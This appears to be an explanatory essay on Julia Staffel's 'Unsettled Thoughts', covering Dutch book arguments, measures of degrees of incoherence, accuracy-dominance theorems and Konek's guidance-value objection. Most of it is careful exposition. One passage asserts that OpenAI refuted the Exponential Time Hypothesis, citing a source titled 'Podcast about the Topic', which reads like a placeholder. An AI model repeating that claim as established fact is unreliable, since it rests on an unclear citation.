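# Julia Staffel's "Unsettled Thoughts" on why approximate coherence matters

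## The objection from limited minds and Staffel's answer

Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) asks why people who can never meet the Bayesian standard of rational belief should care about getting closer to it. Staffel answers that this kind of irrationality comes in degrees and that less irrational beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action, so people can get some of the benefits of meeting the standard by getting closer to it.

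### Credences and the two-bet Dutch book

Bayesians describe a thinker's uncertainty with credences. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. In *Settling the Unsettled* (2021), a critical notice of Staffel's book, Elizabeth Jackson sums up the usual Bayesian view as two demands: a rational thinker's credences must obey the laws of probability, and she must revise them by conditionalization when she learns something new. This means that her new credence in a claim is the credence she previously gave it on the supposition that the evidence was true. Most of Staffel's argument concerns the laws of probability.

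The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a common version of these laws, of which there are three. No credence is lower than 0. Every logical truth gets credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. For example, it cannot both rain and not rain tomorrow, and it is a logical truth that one or the other will happen, so the two credences have to add up to 1. A set of credences is coherent if it fits all three laws and incoherent otherwise.

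The classic argument for coherence uses betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. Paying 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains looks fair to her, because her expected return is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. A bet against rain at the same price looks fair for the same reason. If she buys both, she pays 1.20. Exactly one bet wins, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both her credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could instead buy the two bets from her, and she would collect 0.80 and owe 1.

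A set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose money, is a Dutch book. Her sure loss here is 0.20, and the stake, the amount each bet pays if she wins it, is 1. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, but it led to two theorems. The first is that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who bets at incoherent credences. The second, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, is that no bookmaker can do this to someone who bets at coherent credences, at least with a finite number of bets.

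The theorems don't show that an incoherent person will actually lose money. She may never meet a bookmaker, and if she does, she can decline to bet. If a bookmaker took the other side of the same two bets, she would be sure to gain 0.20. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, the objection to incoherence has to be that it leaves a person open to sure losses. Bayesians also have a separate argument, from accuracy, that doesn't involve bookmakers.

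### Two forms of the objection

Real thinkers are regularly incoherent. For instance, they commit the base rate fallacy when they judge what a positive medical test shows without considering how rare the disease is. Part of the difficulty is the number of possibilities. Someone with opinions on thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions faces more than a billion possible combinations of answers. To be coherent, her credences about those questions must all come from a single way of dividing a total probability of 1 among the combinations. Staffel says in *Philosopher explores what it means to be imperfectly rational*, a University of Colorado Boulder article about the book, that some such tasks are "just too hard for us".

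Critics press the point in two ways. One relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. The hardest case is the law that requires certainty in every logical truth, however long. No mechanical procedure can tell in general whether a sentence is a logical truth, so extra memory and speed would not be enough for a bounded agent (a person or machine with limited time, memory and computing power) to meet the standard fully. A student who meets a long formula, cannot see whether it is a logical truth and gives it credence 0.5 seems to be doing well. Yet if the formula is a logical truth, she is incoherent, and would think it fair to sell for 0.50 a bet on which she is guaranteed to owe 1. It is odd to say that she ought to have been certain when she had no way to find out.

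A Bayesian can reply by giving up the "ought" and treating coherence only as a standard of evaluation. Anyone with incoherent credences is then to that extent irrational, but this doesn't imply that she could have done otherwise. This reply invites the other objection, that the standard is useless. One person might have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain, while another has 0.9 in each. Both are irrational by this standard, as is everyone else, and it gives no way to rank them. Field (2021), reviewing *Unsettled Thoughts* in *Mind*, notes that if rationality is all-or-nothing and beyond our reach, trying to be more rational would seem futile.

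The objection predates Staffel's work on it. Lyle Zynda's *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996) answers epistemologists such as Foley and Plantinga, who had charged that appeals to ideal rationality make probabilism, the view that rational credences are coherent, either implausible or irrelevant. Zynda grants that coherence is not an absolute requirement. He takes it to be an ideal, and argues that an unattainable ideal can still matter as long as we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. He compares coherence to the specification for a cylindrical part. No lathe turns out a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to tell better parts from worse. The specification also gives the machinist a reason to make truer cylinders as the tools improve, and the industry a reason to improve the tools. Zynda also shows how incoherent credences can be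 ordered from less to more coherent.

The comparison does not explain why anyone should want a higher place in that order. In the workshop, a truer cylinder is better because it fits better with the other parts. Credences need a similar explanation. Why is someone whose two credences sum to 1.01 better off than someone whose credences sum to 1.80, if both are incoherent and both are open to a Dutch book? Staffel thinks Bayesians had no good answer. They said that imperfect thinkers should try to approximate the ideal, but their theory could not justify this.

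### Goods that come in shares

Getting closer to an ideal is not always beneficial. Staffel gives the example of a job application, where the successful candidate gets all the benefits and the runner-up gets no more than the candidate in sixth place. Learning a foreign language is different, because each improvement brings more of the benefits of fluency. Someone who will never be fluent can still learn enough to manage a holiday, and later perhaps a course of study. Becoming more coherent is similarly worthwhile if coherence is like the language. If it is like the job, the charge of futility stands, and a higher place in Zynda's ordering brings no benefit to thinkers who remain incoherent.

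Which of the two it resembles depends on the benefit one has in mind. Immunity from Dutch books is like the job, since the person at 1.01 lacks it just as much as the person at 1.80. The amount at risk is another matter. With a stake of 1 on each bet, the person at 1.01 stands to lose 0.01 and the person at 1.80 stands to lose 0.80. So the old betting argument, once we attend to the size of the loss and not just to its possibility, becomes an argument for getting closer to coherence. (It does need a fixed scale of betting, because a large enough stake makes any sure loss large.)

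Staffel's general strategy has three steps. She first asks what coherence is good for, and answers that it helps credences guide action and represent the world. She then shows that credences can do both more or less well, so an incoherent thinker may get some of the benefit of coherence but not all of it. Finally, she looks for a way to measure a thinker's degree of incoherence, which is the distance between the thinker's credences and the nearest coherent ones. She counts a measure as good if shorter distances go with more of the benefit.

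Staffel identifies the value of coherence before choosing a way to measure distance from it. This order matters because there are many possible measures, and she shows that they can disagree about which of two thinkers is more incoherent. Someone who chose a measure for its mathematical convenience could prove that a thinker had moved closer to coherence without showing that she was any better off. Starting from the benefit gives a reason to choose one measure over another, although action and accuracy may call for different measures.

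Jason Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarizes the result as showing that for any incoherent credences, there is some way of nudging them toward coherence that is sure to make them more accurate and less exploitable by a bookmaker. Other moves toward coherence might still make a thinker's credences less accurate.

### Evaluation without advice

Staffel does not tell readers what to do about their own credences. "The theory of degrees of rationality I propose is an evaluative theory", she writes, and she denies that it can settle how particular irrational thinkers should reason or change their minds. An evaluative theory is for assessing a thinker from the outside, while an ameliorative theory is for guiding her from her own point of view. Boris Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, likewise treats approximate coherence as a third-person standard,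 and thinks it unclear how imperfect agents should revise their beliefs. David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, counts Staffel among those who give coherence a strong normative role for bounded agents. His example of such a role is a requirement to be as coherent as one's limitations allow, but Staffel's theory contains no such requirement.

She sets this limit because ameliorative questions are largely empirical. They depend on how people actually reason and how best to teach them to reason well, and she sees no direct way to get from an evaluation of someone's credences to instructions for changing them. In *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, Staffel (2017) also argues that non-ideal agents do not always get the best results by following the rules that suit ideal ones. The rain case illustrates how such rules can fail. Suppose the person with credence 0.6 in rain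 and 0.6 in no rain needs a credence that tomorrow's match will go ahead, and knows that it will go ahead if and only if there is no rain. She can copy her credence in no rain, which gives 0.6, or subtract her credence in rain from 1, which gives 0.4. A coherent thinker would get the same number either way, so the ideal rules do not settle which method she should use. Telling her to move toward the nearest coherent credences does not help much either. She could find them for two claims, but with thirty questions, finding them may be just the kind of calculation that was too hard in the first place.

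Jackson was "slightly disappointed" by the limit. The book aimed in part to give an account of rationality for non-ideal thinkers, and she says it would be nice if those thinkers could use it. She also doubts Staffel's reason for the limit. Moral philosophers try to find out which action-guiding norms are true, which seems a separate task from working out how to teach morality to children. Similarly, an epistemologist could ask which norms apply to a thinker, given her attitudes and situation, without mainly doing psychology.

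Jackson seems right about this, since the question of what the person in the rain case should believe about the match is not about teaching methods. Still, the gap harms the book's usefulness more than Staffel's main argument. The charge of irrelevance was that Bayesians could not tell better from worse among imperfect thinkers, and an evaluative theory is enough to answer it. Such a theory avoids the objection from "ought" implies "can" more than it answers it, because it puts nobody under an obligation. It can also help research on human reasoning errors, which Staffel mentions in the University of Colorado Boulder article, by showing whether a given error is bad or trivial. In the same article, she advises ordinary reasoners to study some probability and the common fallacies so that they can recognise the situations that trigger them. This advice is sensible, but it is empirical, and people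 can follow it without a distance measure.

Logical truths cause trouble even for evaluation. Suppose two students face the same unfamiliar logical truth, and one has credence 0.5 in it while the other has credence 1. Many people would call the first student rational, but she is the one who breaks the laws of probability. Staffel suggests distinguishing whether an attitude is the rational one to have (propositional rationality) from whether the thinker holds it in a rational way (doxastic rationality). The student with credence 1 then has the rational credence but does not hold it rationally, while the student with credence 0.5 holds her credence rationally even though it is not the rational one to have.

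Jackson finds this suggestion attractive but has two reservations. Accepting it would mean giving up the standard philosophical view that an attitude someone holds rationally must also be a rational one to have. The suggestion also works only if everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those a thinker could never work out even with unlimited time, and Jackson is not convinced that evidence does this. Anyone who shares her doubt will suspect that Bayesians have chosen the wrong ideal, in which case being close to it matters less.

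In the later chapters of *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel extends the theory to thinkers who are subject to norms besides coherence, such as fitting one's credences to known chances. She leans toward measuring how far their credences are from the nearest ones that satisfy all the norms at once. She also shows that an incoherent thinker can always form credences in new claims without becoming more incoherent. Finally, she argues that people have outright beliefs as well as credences because treating a very likely claim as true simplifies reasoning, even if it makes them slightly incoherent.

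## Measuring incoherence by the sure loss it allows

Staffel chose a measure based on betting after finding faults in several alternatives.

### Counting coherent parts

Zynda's ordering depends on which parts of a person's credences are coherent on their own. It cannot rank either of the two people whose credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.01 and 1.80 above the other, because in both cases each credence is coherent by itself and the pair is not. Zynda himself noted that someone whose credences were all numerically close to coherent ones could still do very badly on his account, because very little of her opinion would be exactly coherent. He thought closeness was a second sense of "more coherent" that deserved its own theory. Staffel thinks closeness is the sense that matters here.

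Computer scientists who work with inconsistent collections of probabilities have instead tried counting minimal incoherent sets, which are groups of credences that are incoherent together but become coherent if you drop any one of them. Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsistency and Modelling*, compares credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation with a single credence of 0.1 in a contradiction. Each case contains one minimal incoherent set, so the two are equally bad by a simple count. If the count is weighted so that a set of two credences scores a half and a set of one scores 1, the credence in the contradiction is twice as bad. Yet that credence is only 0.1 above the correct value of 0, while the pair's sum is 0.2 above the correct value of 1.

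Counts also change abruptly. If someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 raises the second to 0.401, the count goes from 0 to 1, and raising that credence further to 0.9 leaves the count at 1. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that no measure can meet all three of the conditions we might want: it is 0 for coherent credences only, it changes slightly when the credences change slightly, and it stays the same when someone adds a credence that belongs to no minimal incoherent set. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) had claimed that its own measure met all three. De Bona and Finger keep the first two conditions and weaken the third, which allows measures based on distance.

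### Putting a limit on the stakes

Betting losses reflect the size of an error. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 in a claim q and 0.6 in not-q. If a bookmaker sells her a bet on each with a stake of 1, she is sure to lose 0.10.

With stakes of 1,000 she would lose 100, so the raw loss doesn't measure how incoherent she is. For this reason, the paper *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test of whether the probabilities that language models give are incoherent.

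In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, the statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) keep the information about size by treating each bet as an investment and dividing the sure loss by the amount invested. The result is a rate, much like an interest rate, so doubling every stake leaves it unchanged.

We can measure how much someone has invested in different ways, for example by the sum of the stakes or by the largest stake. With either measure, the degree of incoherence is the highest ratio of sure loss to investment that a bookmaker could achieve by choosing which bets to make and how large to make them.

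For q, equal stakes are best for the bookmaker. If the bet on q paid 1 and the bet on not-q paid 0.9, the woman would spend 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04. She would get back 1 if q were true, so her guaranteed loss would be 0.04. With a stake of 1 on each bet, she is sure to lose 0.10. Dividing that loss by the sum of the stakes, 2, gives 0.05, and dividing it by the largest stake gives 0.1.

### The swamping problem

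The choice between these options seems to be more than a matter of units when someone's credences have more than one fault. For example, someone might have credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p and 0.9 in a tautology (a logical truth). A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her in two ways. He can sell her bets on p and not-p, as before, and she loses 0.10 on stakes that total 2. He can also buy a bet on the tautology from her for 0.90. She is certain to owe him 1, so she loses 0.10 on a stake of 1.

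If we divide the sure loss by the sum of the stakes, the rate is 0.05 for the first book and 0.1 for the second. Making both books gives a loss of 0.20 on total stakes of 3, a rate of about 0.067. A bookmaker who wants the highest rate will therefore bet only on the tautology, so the agent's degree of incoherence is 0.1. If we divide by the largest stake instead, he does best by making both books, and her degree of incoherence is 0.2.

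So the first option measures only the worst fault, and the others don't affect the result. This is the swamping problem. It arises because if you add the numerators of two fractions and add their denominators, the resulting fraction always lies between the original two (or equals both). Combining a bad Dutch book with a milder one therefore gives a lower rate than the bad one alone.

For Staffel's purposes this is a serious defect. The person in the example could fully correct her credences in p and not-p and still score 0.1. The measure can also rank people in the wrong order. Suppose someone has credence 0.59 in each side of ten unrelated questions. Measured by the sum of the stakes, she is less incoherent than someone whose only fault is a credence of 0.9 in a tautology.

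| Credences | Divided by the sum of the stakes | Divided by the largest stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in q, 0.6 in not-q | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 in a tautology | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p, 0.9 in a tautology | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.59 in each side of ten unrelated questions | 0.09 | 1.8 |

A related measure can also ignore some of a person's credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, discuss the rate of profit, which is the bookmaker's sure gain divided by the amount he puts up. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and someone has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in them. If the bookmaker sells her a bet on each, he gains 0.5 and puts up 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5, a rate of 1/3. If he ignores the third claim, his sure gain falls to 0.3, but he puts up only 0.7, so the rate rises to 3/7. For someone with a credence of 0.5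 in each claim, the rate is 1/3, although both sets of credences sum to 1.5. Dividing the sure gain by the largest stake instead gives 0.5 for both people.

Staffel prefers to divide by the largest stake. It counts every fault, and so gives people credit for each one they repair.

### Why the sure loss is a distance

Dividing by the largest stake is equivalent to forbidding stakes above 1. With that limit, the largest sure loss a bookmaker can inflict equals the Manhattan distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent ones, a result that De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, credit to De Bona and Finger. The Manhattan distance between two lists of numbers is the sum of the absolute differences between them. In the case of q, for example, the distance from 0.5 and 0.6 to the coherent credences 0.45 and 0.55 is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

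The proof is short. Let cᵢ be the person's credence in the i-th claim, and let vᵢ be 1 if that claim is true and 0 if it is false. The bookmaker chooses a stake sᵢ between −1 and 1 for each claim. A positive stake means that he sells her the bet, and a negative one means that he buys it from her. Her total loss is

s₁(c₁ − v₁) + s₂(c₂ − v₂) + … + sₙ(cₙ − vₙ).

How much the bettor loses depends on which claims turn out to be true. Her sure loss is the least she can lose across all possible cases, and the bookmaker wants to make it as large as he can.

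If we give each possible case a probability, her average loss is Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the resulting probability of the i-th claim. The numbers p₁ to pₙ are coherent, and every coherent list arises in this way. Her average loss is never below her smallest possible loss, and the two are equal if all the probability goes to the case where she loses least. So her sure loss is also the minimum of this sum over all coherent lists p.

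The bookmaker maximises this minimum. Von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us swap the order, because the sum is linear in the stakes and in p, and because both come from closed, bounded and convex sets. We can therefore fix p first and let the bookmaker respond. His best response is a stake of 1 wherever her credence is above pᵢ and −1 wherever it is below, so each claim contributes |cᵢ − pᵢ|. In one line:

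largest sure loss = maxₛ minₚ Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ) = minₚ maxₛ Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ) = minₚ Σ |cᵢ − pᵢ|.

The last expression is the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent credences.

The same proof explains swamping. If the limit applies to the sum of the stakes (ignoring their signs), the bookmaker does best by putting everything on the one claim with the largest gap. The degree of incoherence is then the largest gap, with p chosen to make that gap as small as possible. In the example with the tautology, the gaps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. They sum to 0.2, and the largest is 0.1, as in the table.

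De Bona (2017), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, points out that this kind of equivalence gives a meaning to the distances that AI researchers had used as a convenient tool, and provides efficient ways to compute the Dutch book measures that came from philosophy.

The conjunction fallacy, in which people think two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself, is a good test. Say someone has credence 0.3 in A and 0.5 in "A and B". The bookmaker sells her a bet on "A and B" for 0.50 and buys from her a bet on A for 0.30, so she is down 0.20 at the start. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. If A and B are both true, she collects 1 and owes 1. If A is false, neither bet pays. If A is true and B is false, she owes 1 and collects nothing. She loses at least 0.20 in every case.

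Coherence requires her credence in A to be at least as high as her credence in "A and B". She could raise the first to 0.5, lower the second to 0.3, or move both to 0.4. Each option changes her credences by a total of 0.2, so her distance from coherence equals the sure loss. There can be many nearest coherent credences, so the measure does not always pick out a single correction.

### What the number leaves out

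The degree of incoherence is a maximum. A person at 0.2 could lose that much to a bookmaker who knew her credences and chose his bets perfectly, but this is no forecast of what she will lose. Nor does a score of 0 mean that her opinions are sensible, since someone can be coherently certain of a falsehood. (Konek also doubts that sure loss is the right measure of practical value.)

A person's degree of incoherence can grow as she forms more opinions. Adding an opinion never lowers it, because the bookmaker can always ignore the new one. Someone whose credences sum to 1.01 on each of twenty unrelated questions has a degree of incoherence of 0.20. So does someone with only two credences, on a single question, that sum to 1.20. It would be odd to call them equally bad reasoners. Dividing by the number of credences would give them different scores, but then anyone could improve her score by forming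 many coherent opinions about trivia. The total is best for comparing people who have opinions on the same claims, or one person before and after a change of mind.

This measure can also be very hard to compute. Even finding out whether it is 0 means solving probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given set of probabilities for a list of claims is coherent. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. In the data, each gene is present in 60% of patients. The hypothesis conflicts with the data in a way that is easy to miss. Patients have 1.8 of the genes on average, but the hypothesis requires an average of at least 2.

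Suppose the doctor is certain of the hypothesis and, for each of the three genes, has credence 0.6 that a given patient has it. All the bets pay 1 if they win. For each pair of genes, a bookmaker can charge her 1 for a bet that at least one of the two is present. He can then buy a bet on each gene from her for 0.60. She pays 3 and receives 1.80, and after the bets are settled she has lost at least 0.20 whichever genes the patient has. Her distance from coherence is also 0.20, since raising one of the three credences to 0.8 is enough to make her coherent.

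Three genes allow eight combinations, and each further yes-or-no question doubles the number. As Finger explains, probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. NP-completeness doesn't mean that the time needed must grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that it must for a basic problem in logic, but OpenAI refuted this in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*.

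In practice, programs start with a few combinations instead of listing them all. They find the best answer these allow, then look for another combination that would improve it, and repeat until none would. Finger's 2016 slides show that this works for the Manhattan distance, which leads to a linear program. Doing the same for ordinary straight-line distance was still an open problem.

The student with credence 0.5 in a logical truth has a degree of incoherence of at least 0.5, but nobody can tell her so without first recognising the proposition as a logical truth. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) nevertheless propose rates of incoherence as a guide for people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. This problem is less pressing for Staffel, because she evaluates thinkers from the outside, and the evaluator may know more logic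 than the student.

### No bookmaker required

An incoherent person may never meet a bookmaker, and this is a problem for the measure too. If incoherence were bad only because it could lose you money, a sure loss of 0.20 would be no worse than one of 0.01 for someone who never meets a bookmaker, since neither loss would happen.

The usual reply is that the bets only illustrate an existing fault. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different values at the same time. The woman with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q thinks 0.50 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if q is true. But she could get the same result by setting aside 1 and selling a bet on not-q for 0.60. She would keep the 1 if q were true and hand it over if not, at a net cost of 0.40. So she values the same prospect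 at both 0.50 and 0.40, and the bookmaker only exploits the difference.

That difference is 0.10, which equals her degree of incoherence. I think this is the best reason to take the size of the loss seriously, and not just its existence.

 A yes-or-no test of the kind in *From Prompts to Posteriors* discards this information.

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) agrees that the money is irrelevant, but he doesn't think the fault lies in how people value bets. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident in P than in "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with her beliefs, even though she wouldn't care about any bet.

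On Christensen's account, a credence of 2/3 sanctions a bet at 2:1 odds as fair, other things being equal. The person may still have good reasons to turn the bet down, such as a dislike of risk. If someone can work out how to make a guaranteed profit from a set of odds without knowing anything about the world, the odds are defective. If one person's credences sanction all of those odds, the credences are defective too. Christensen admits that this argument is not conclusive. It also shows only that incoherent credences are defective, and the further claim that some are more defective than others depends on a measure like Staffel's.

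Armendt considers another objection, which is harder to dismiss. Dutch book arguments rely on the assumption that two bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Someone might think two bets are each fairly priced but refuse to pay both prices for the pair, because having one changes what the other is worth to her. The assumption is easier to accept when the stakes are small compared with what she owns, since winning or losing one bet then barely changes the value of the next. Limiting each stake to 1 helps, because the unit can be a penny.

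## Which changes toward coherence are improvements

A change that lowers someone's sure loss can still take her beliefs further from the truth. Konek describes Joshua, who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads on its next toss and 0.2 that it will land tails. These credences sum to 0.4 instead of 1, so with a stake of 1 on each bet his sure loss is 0.6. He could remove it by raising both credences to 0.5, or by leaving heads at 0.2 and raising tails to 0.8.

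These two corrections affect his accuracy differently. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared gaps between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Whichever way the coin lands, Joshua's current score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and credence 0.5 in each side would lower it to 0.5. With 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, his score would fall to 0.08 if the coin landed tails but rise to 1.28 if it landed heads. Only the even credences accuracy-dominate his current ones, meaning they are more accurate whatever happens.

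### The straight path

Bayesians already knew that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that accuracy-dominate them. But someone who can't become fully coherent can't adopt those credences. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that if she moves every credence the same fraction of the way toward its value in the nearest coherent set, she still becomes less incoherent and more accurate in every possible case.

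The theorem holds for any measure of inaccuracy that meets four conditions:

- It is additive: a person's total inaccuracy is the sum of the scores for her individual credences.
- It is continuous: a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump.
- It is strictly proper: if a claim has probability p, a credence of p has a better expected score than any other credence.
- It is convex: the score for a mixture of two credences is never worse than the same mixture of their scores.

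The Brier score meets all four conditions. The plain gap between credence and truth value is not strictly proper, because exaggerating one's confidence can reduce the expected gap. If the chance of rain is 0.8, someone with credence 0.8 has an expected gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while someone certain of rain has an expected gap of 0.2. Convexity is the most disputed condition, and some strictly proper measures lack it.

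Each such measure has its own distance, and "nearest" in the theorem means nearest by that distance. The Brier score uses the square of the straight-line distance, so the coherent credences nearest to Joshua's are 0.5 and 0.5. By Manhattan distance, 0.2 and 0.8 are just as near, because either correction changes his credences by a total of 0.6.

The sure loss falls as a person's credences move straight toward any coherent credences. Let b be her credences, n the nearest coherent ones by Manhattan distance, and c any coherent credences. Suppose she moves halfway from b to c. The credences halfway from n to c are coherent, because a mixture of coherent credences is coherent, and they differ from her new credences by half the difference between b and n. So her distance from coherence has at least halved. The same reasoning works for any other fraction of the way.

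Whether a change improves accuracy depends more on which coherent credences it moves toward. If we plot Joshua's two credences on a graph, the coherent pairs form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of that line represent the two possible truths. The shortest route to the line meets it at a right angle, so following that route brings him closer to every point on the line, including both ends.

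For other measures the proof uses convexity. Now let n be the nearest coherent credences on the measure's own distance. These accuracy-dominate b. If the person has covered a fraction t of the way from b to n, then in every possible case

score of (1 − t)b + tn ≤ (1 − t) × score of b + t × score of n < score of b.

The nearest coherent credences for accuracy need not be the nearest for betting, so it wasn't obvious that a single way of changing one's credences could bring both benefits. The same two authors showed in 2018 that one does. On the sure-loss measure that Staffel prefers, moving toward the credences that are nearest for accuracy also reduces a person's sure loss, because those credences are coherent.

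All of this concerns changes to credences, not to methods of reasoning. Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, past a certain point, methods that make people more accurate often make them less coherent.

### What Joshua knows about the coin

In Konek's example, Joshua also knows that the coin is biased, with a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is therefore exactly right, and only his credence in tails is at fault.

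The table compares moves toward the even credences with moves toward the known chances. The last column gives the average of the two Brier scores, weighted by those chances.

| Credences in heads and tails | Sure loss | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 (Joshua now) | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (halfway to even) | 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
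| 0.2 and 0.5 (halfway to the chances) | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Both halfway moves halve the sure loss. The move toward even credences is certain to make Joshua more accurate, while the move toward the chances will make him less accurate if the coin lands heads. Yet he should expect the move toward the chances to do much better. It does better in expectation on every strictly proper measure, because a credence of 0.5 in tails is closer to the chance than 0.35 is, and he keeps the correct credence in heads.

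Every pair of credences that accuracy-dominates Joshua's on the Brier score has a credence in heads above 0.2, so to get a guaranteed improvement in accuracy he would have to give up the one opinion his evidence supports. Konek quotes James Joyce, who pioneered the accuracy argument for coherence, as saying that someone with Joshua's evidence should not adopt any of the dominating credences.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the straight path is an improvement but not that it is the best one available. Staffel calls the straight path reasonable for people with no information about which of their credences needs more revision, and Joshua has such information. But his case does limit what anyone can conclude from a guarantee, because a change that is certain to help may be worse than one that will probably help a lot more.

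### Credences as guides to action

Konek's main objection concerns the practical side of Staffel's argument. Suppose Joshua must choose between two options. The cautious one pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if tails. The bold one costs him 1 if heads and pays 6 if tails. For someone with credence x in heads, the cautious option is worth 3x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − x, and the bold one is worth −x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 7x. They are worth the same when x is 1/3.

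With a credence of 0.2 in heads, Joshua picks the bold option, which has an expected value of 4.6 given the real chances. Once his credence in heads passes 1/3, he picks the cautious option, which has an expected value of only 3.8. Moving halfway to even credences takes him past that point. The move halves his sure loss and is guaranteed to improve his accuracy, but it leads him to make a worse choice.

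Joshua's credence in tails, by contrast, is 0.2, and it supports the cautious option until it rises above 2/3. Moving toward even credences never raises it that far, but moving toward the chances eventually does. Konek assesses each credence separately and adds up the results, since an incoherent person has no single view of what the options are worth.

The pattern holds for every choice between two options that depends on the coin. Each choice has a threshold at which the favored option changes, and a credence leads to the better choice if it is on the same side of the threshold as the chance. Moving a credence toward the chance cannot take it from the right side to the wrong one. So credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, which a bookmaker can exploit, guide Joshua at least as well in expectation as the coherent 0.5 and 0.5, and sometimes better. Konek concludes that openness to a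 Dutch book is a sign of a practical defect, but that the size of the sure loss does not measure how well credences guide action.

He proposes replacing the sure loss with guidance value, which is how good the actions are that a set of credences recommends, averaged over decision problems. For each decision, we take the best result available and subtract the result of the recommended action. In Joshua's case, the bold option falls short by 4 if the coin lands heads, and the cautious one falls short by 2 if it lands tails. The average shortfall of a credence x is then

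- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) n(t) dt if the claim is true,
- ∫₀ˣ t n(t) dt if the claim is false.

Here t is the threshold of a decision and n(t) is the weight given to decisions with that threshold. Acting on a credence in a true claim leads to a bad decision when the credence is below the threshold, and acting on a credence in a false claim does so when the credence is above it.

If every threshold has the same weight, 2, the formulas give (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. So for someone equally likely to face any threshold, accuracy and guidance value are the same quantity, and the straight path improves both. Other weights give other strictly proper scores. Therefore, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are certain to give better guidance on average.

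When the weights behind a person's accuracy measure, m(t), differ from the weights on her decisions, n(t), a step that is certain to improve accuracy may not be certain to improve guidance. Konek therefore needs what he calls the Similarity Postulate. For credences x in a claim and y in its negation, let r be m(x)/n(x) divided by m(y)/n(y). If x + y is more than 1, both r and 1/r must be smaller than xy/((1 − x)(1 − y)). If x + y is less than 1, both must be larger.

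The postulate rules out some combinations of popular measures. For credences of 0.9 and 0.2, the fraction is 0.18/0.08 = 2.25. If accuracy follows the logarithmic score and guidance the spherical score (two other popular strictly proper measures), r is about 2.35 and the condition fails, so no step from those credences is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance. The Brier score is similar enough to either of the others to meet the condition.

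Joshua always meets the condition, because his two credences are equal and r is 1. So some small step is certain to improve both his accuracy and his guidance value, whatever the weights. Moving toward the chances is a different step, and it would make him less accurate if the coin landed heads. Konek's repair gives Staffel a better measure of practical value, but the case for following the evidence still depends on expected results.

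Konek admits that he has no proper defence of the postulate. The weights on decisions reflect which choices someone is likely to face, and it is unclear why these should match whatever determines the right measure of accuracy. The weights may also change from one situation to the next. His proof covers only a single claim and its negation, and only choices between two options. But he doesn't need convexity, so his argument applies to the spherical score, which Staffel's argument excludes. Staffel responded in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek* (2022).

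### Comparing people on different paths

The theorem compares a person with herself at different points on one path. This is not enough for Staffel's larger aim of telling better from worse among imperfect thinkers in general, as Giacomo Molinari (2024) argues in *An accuracy characterisation of approximate coherence*.

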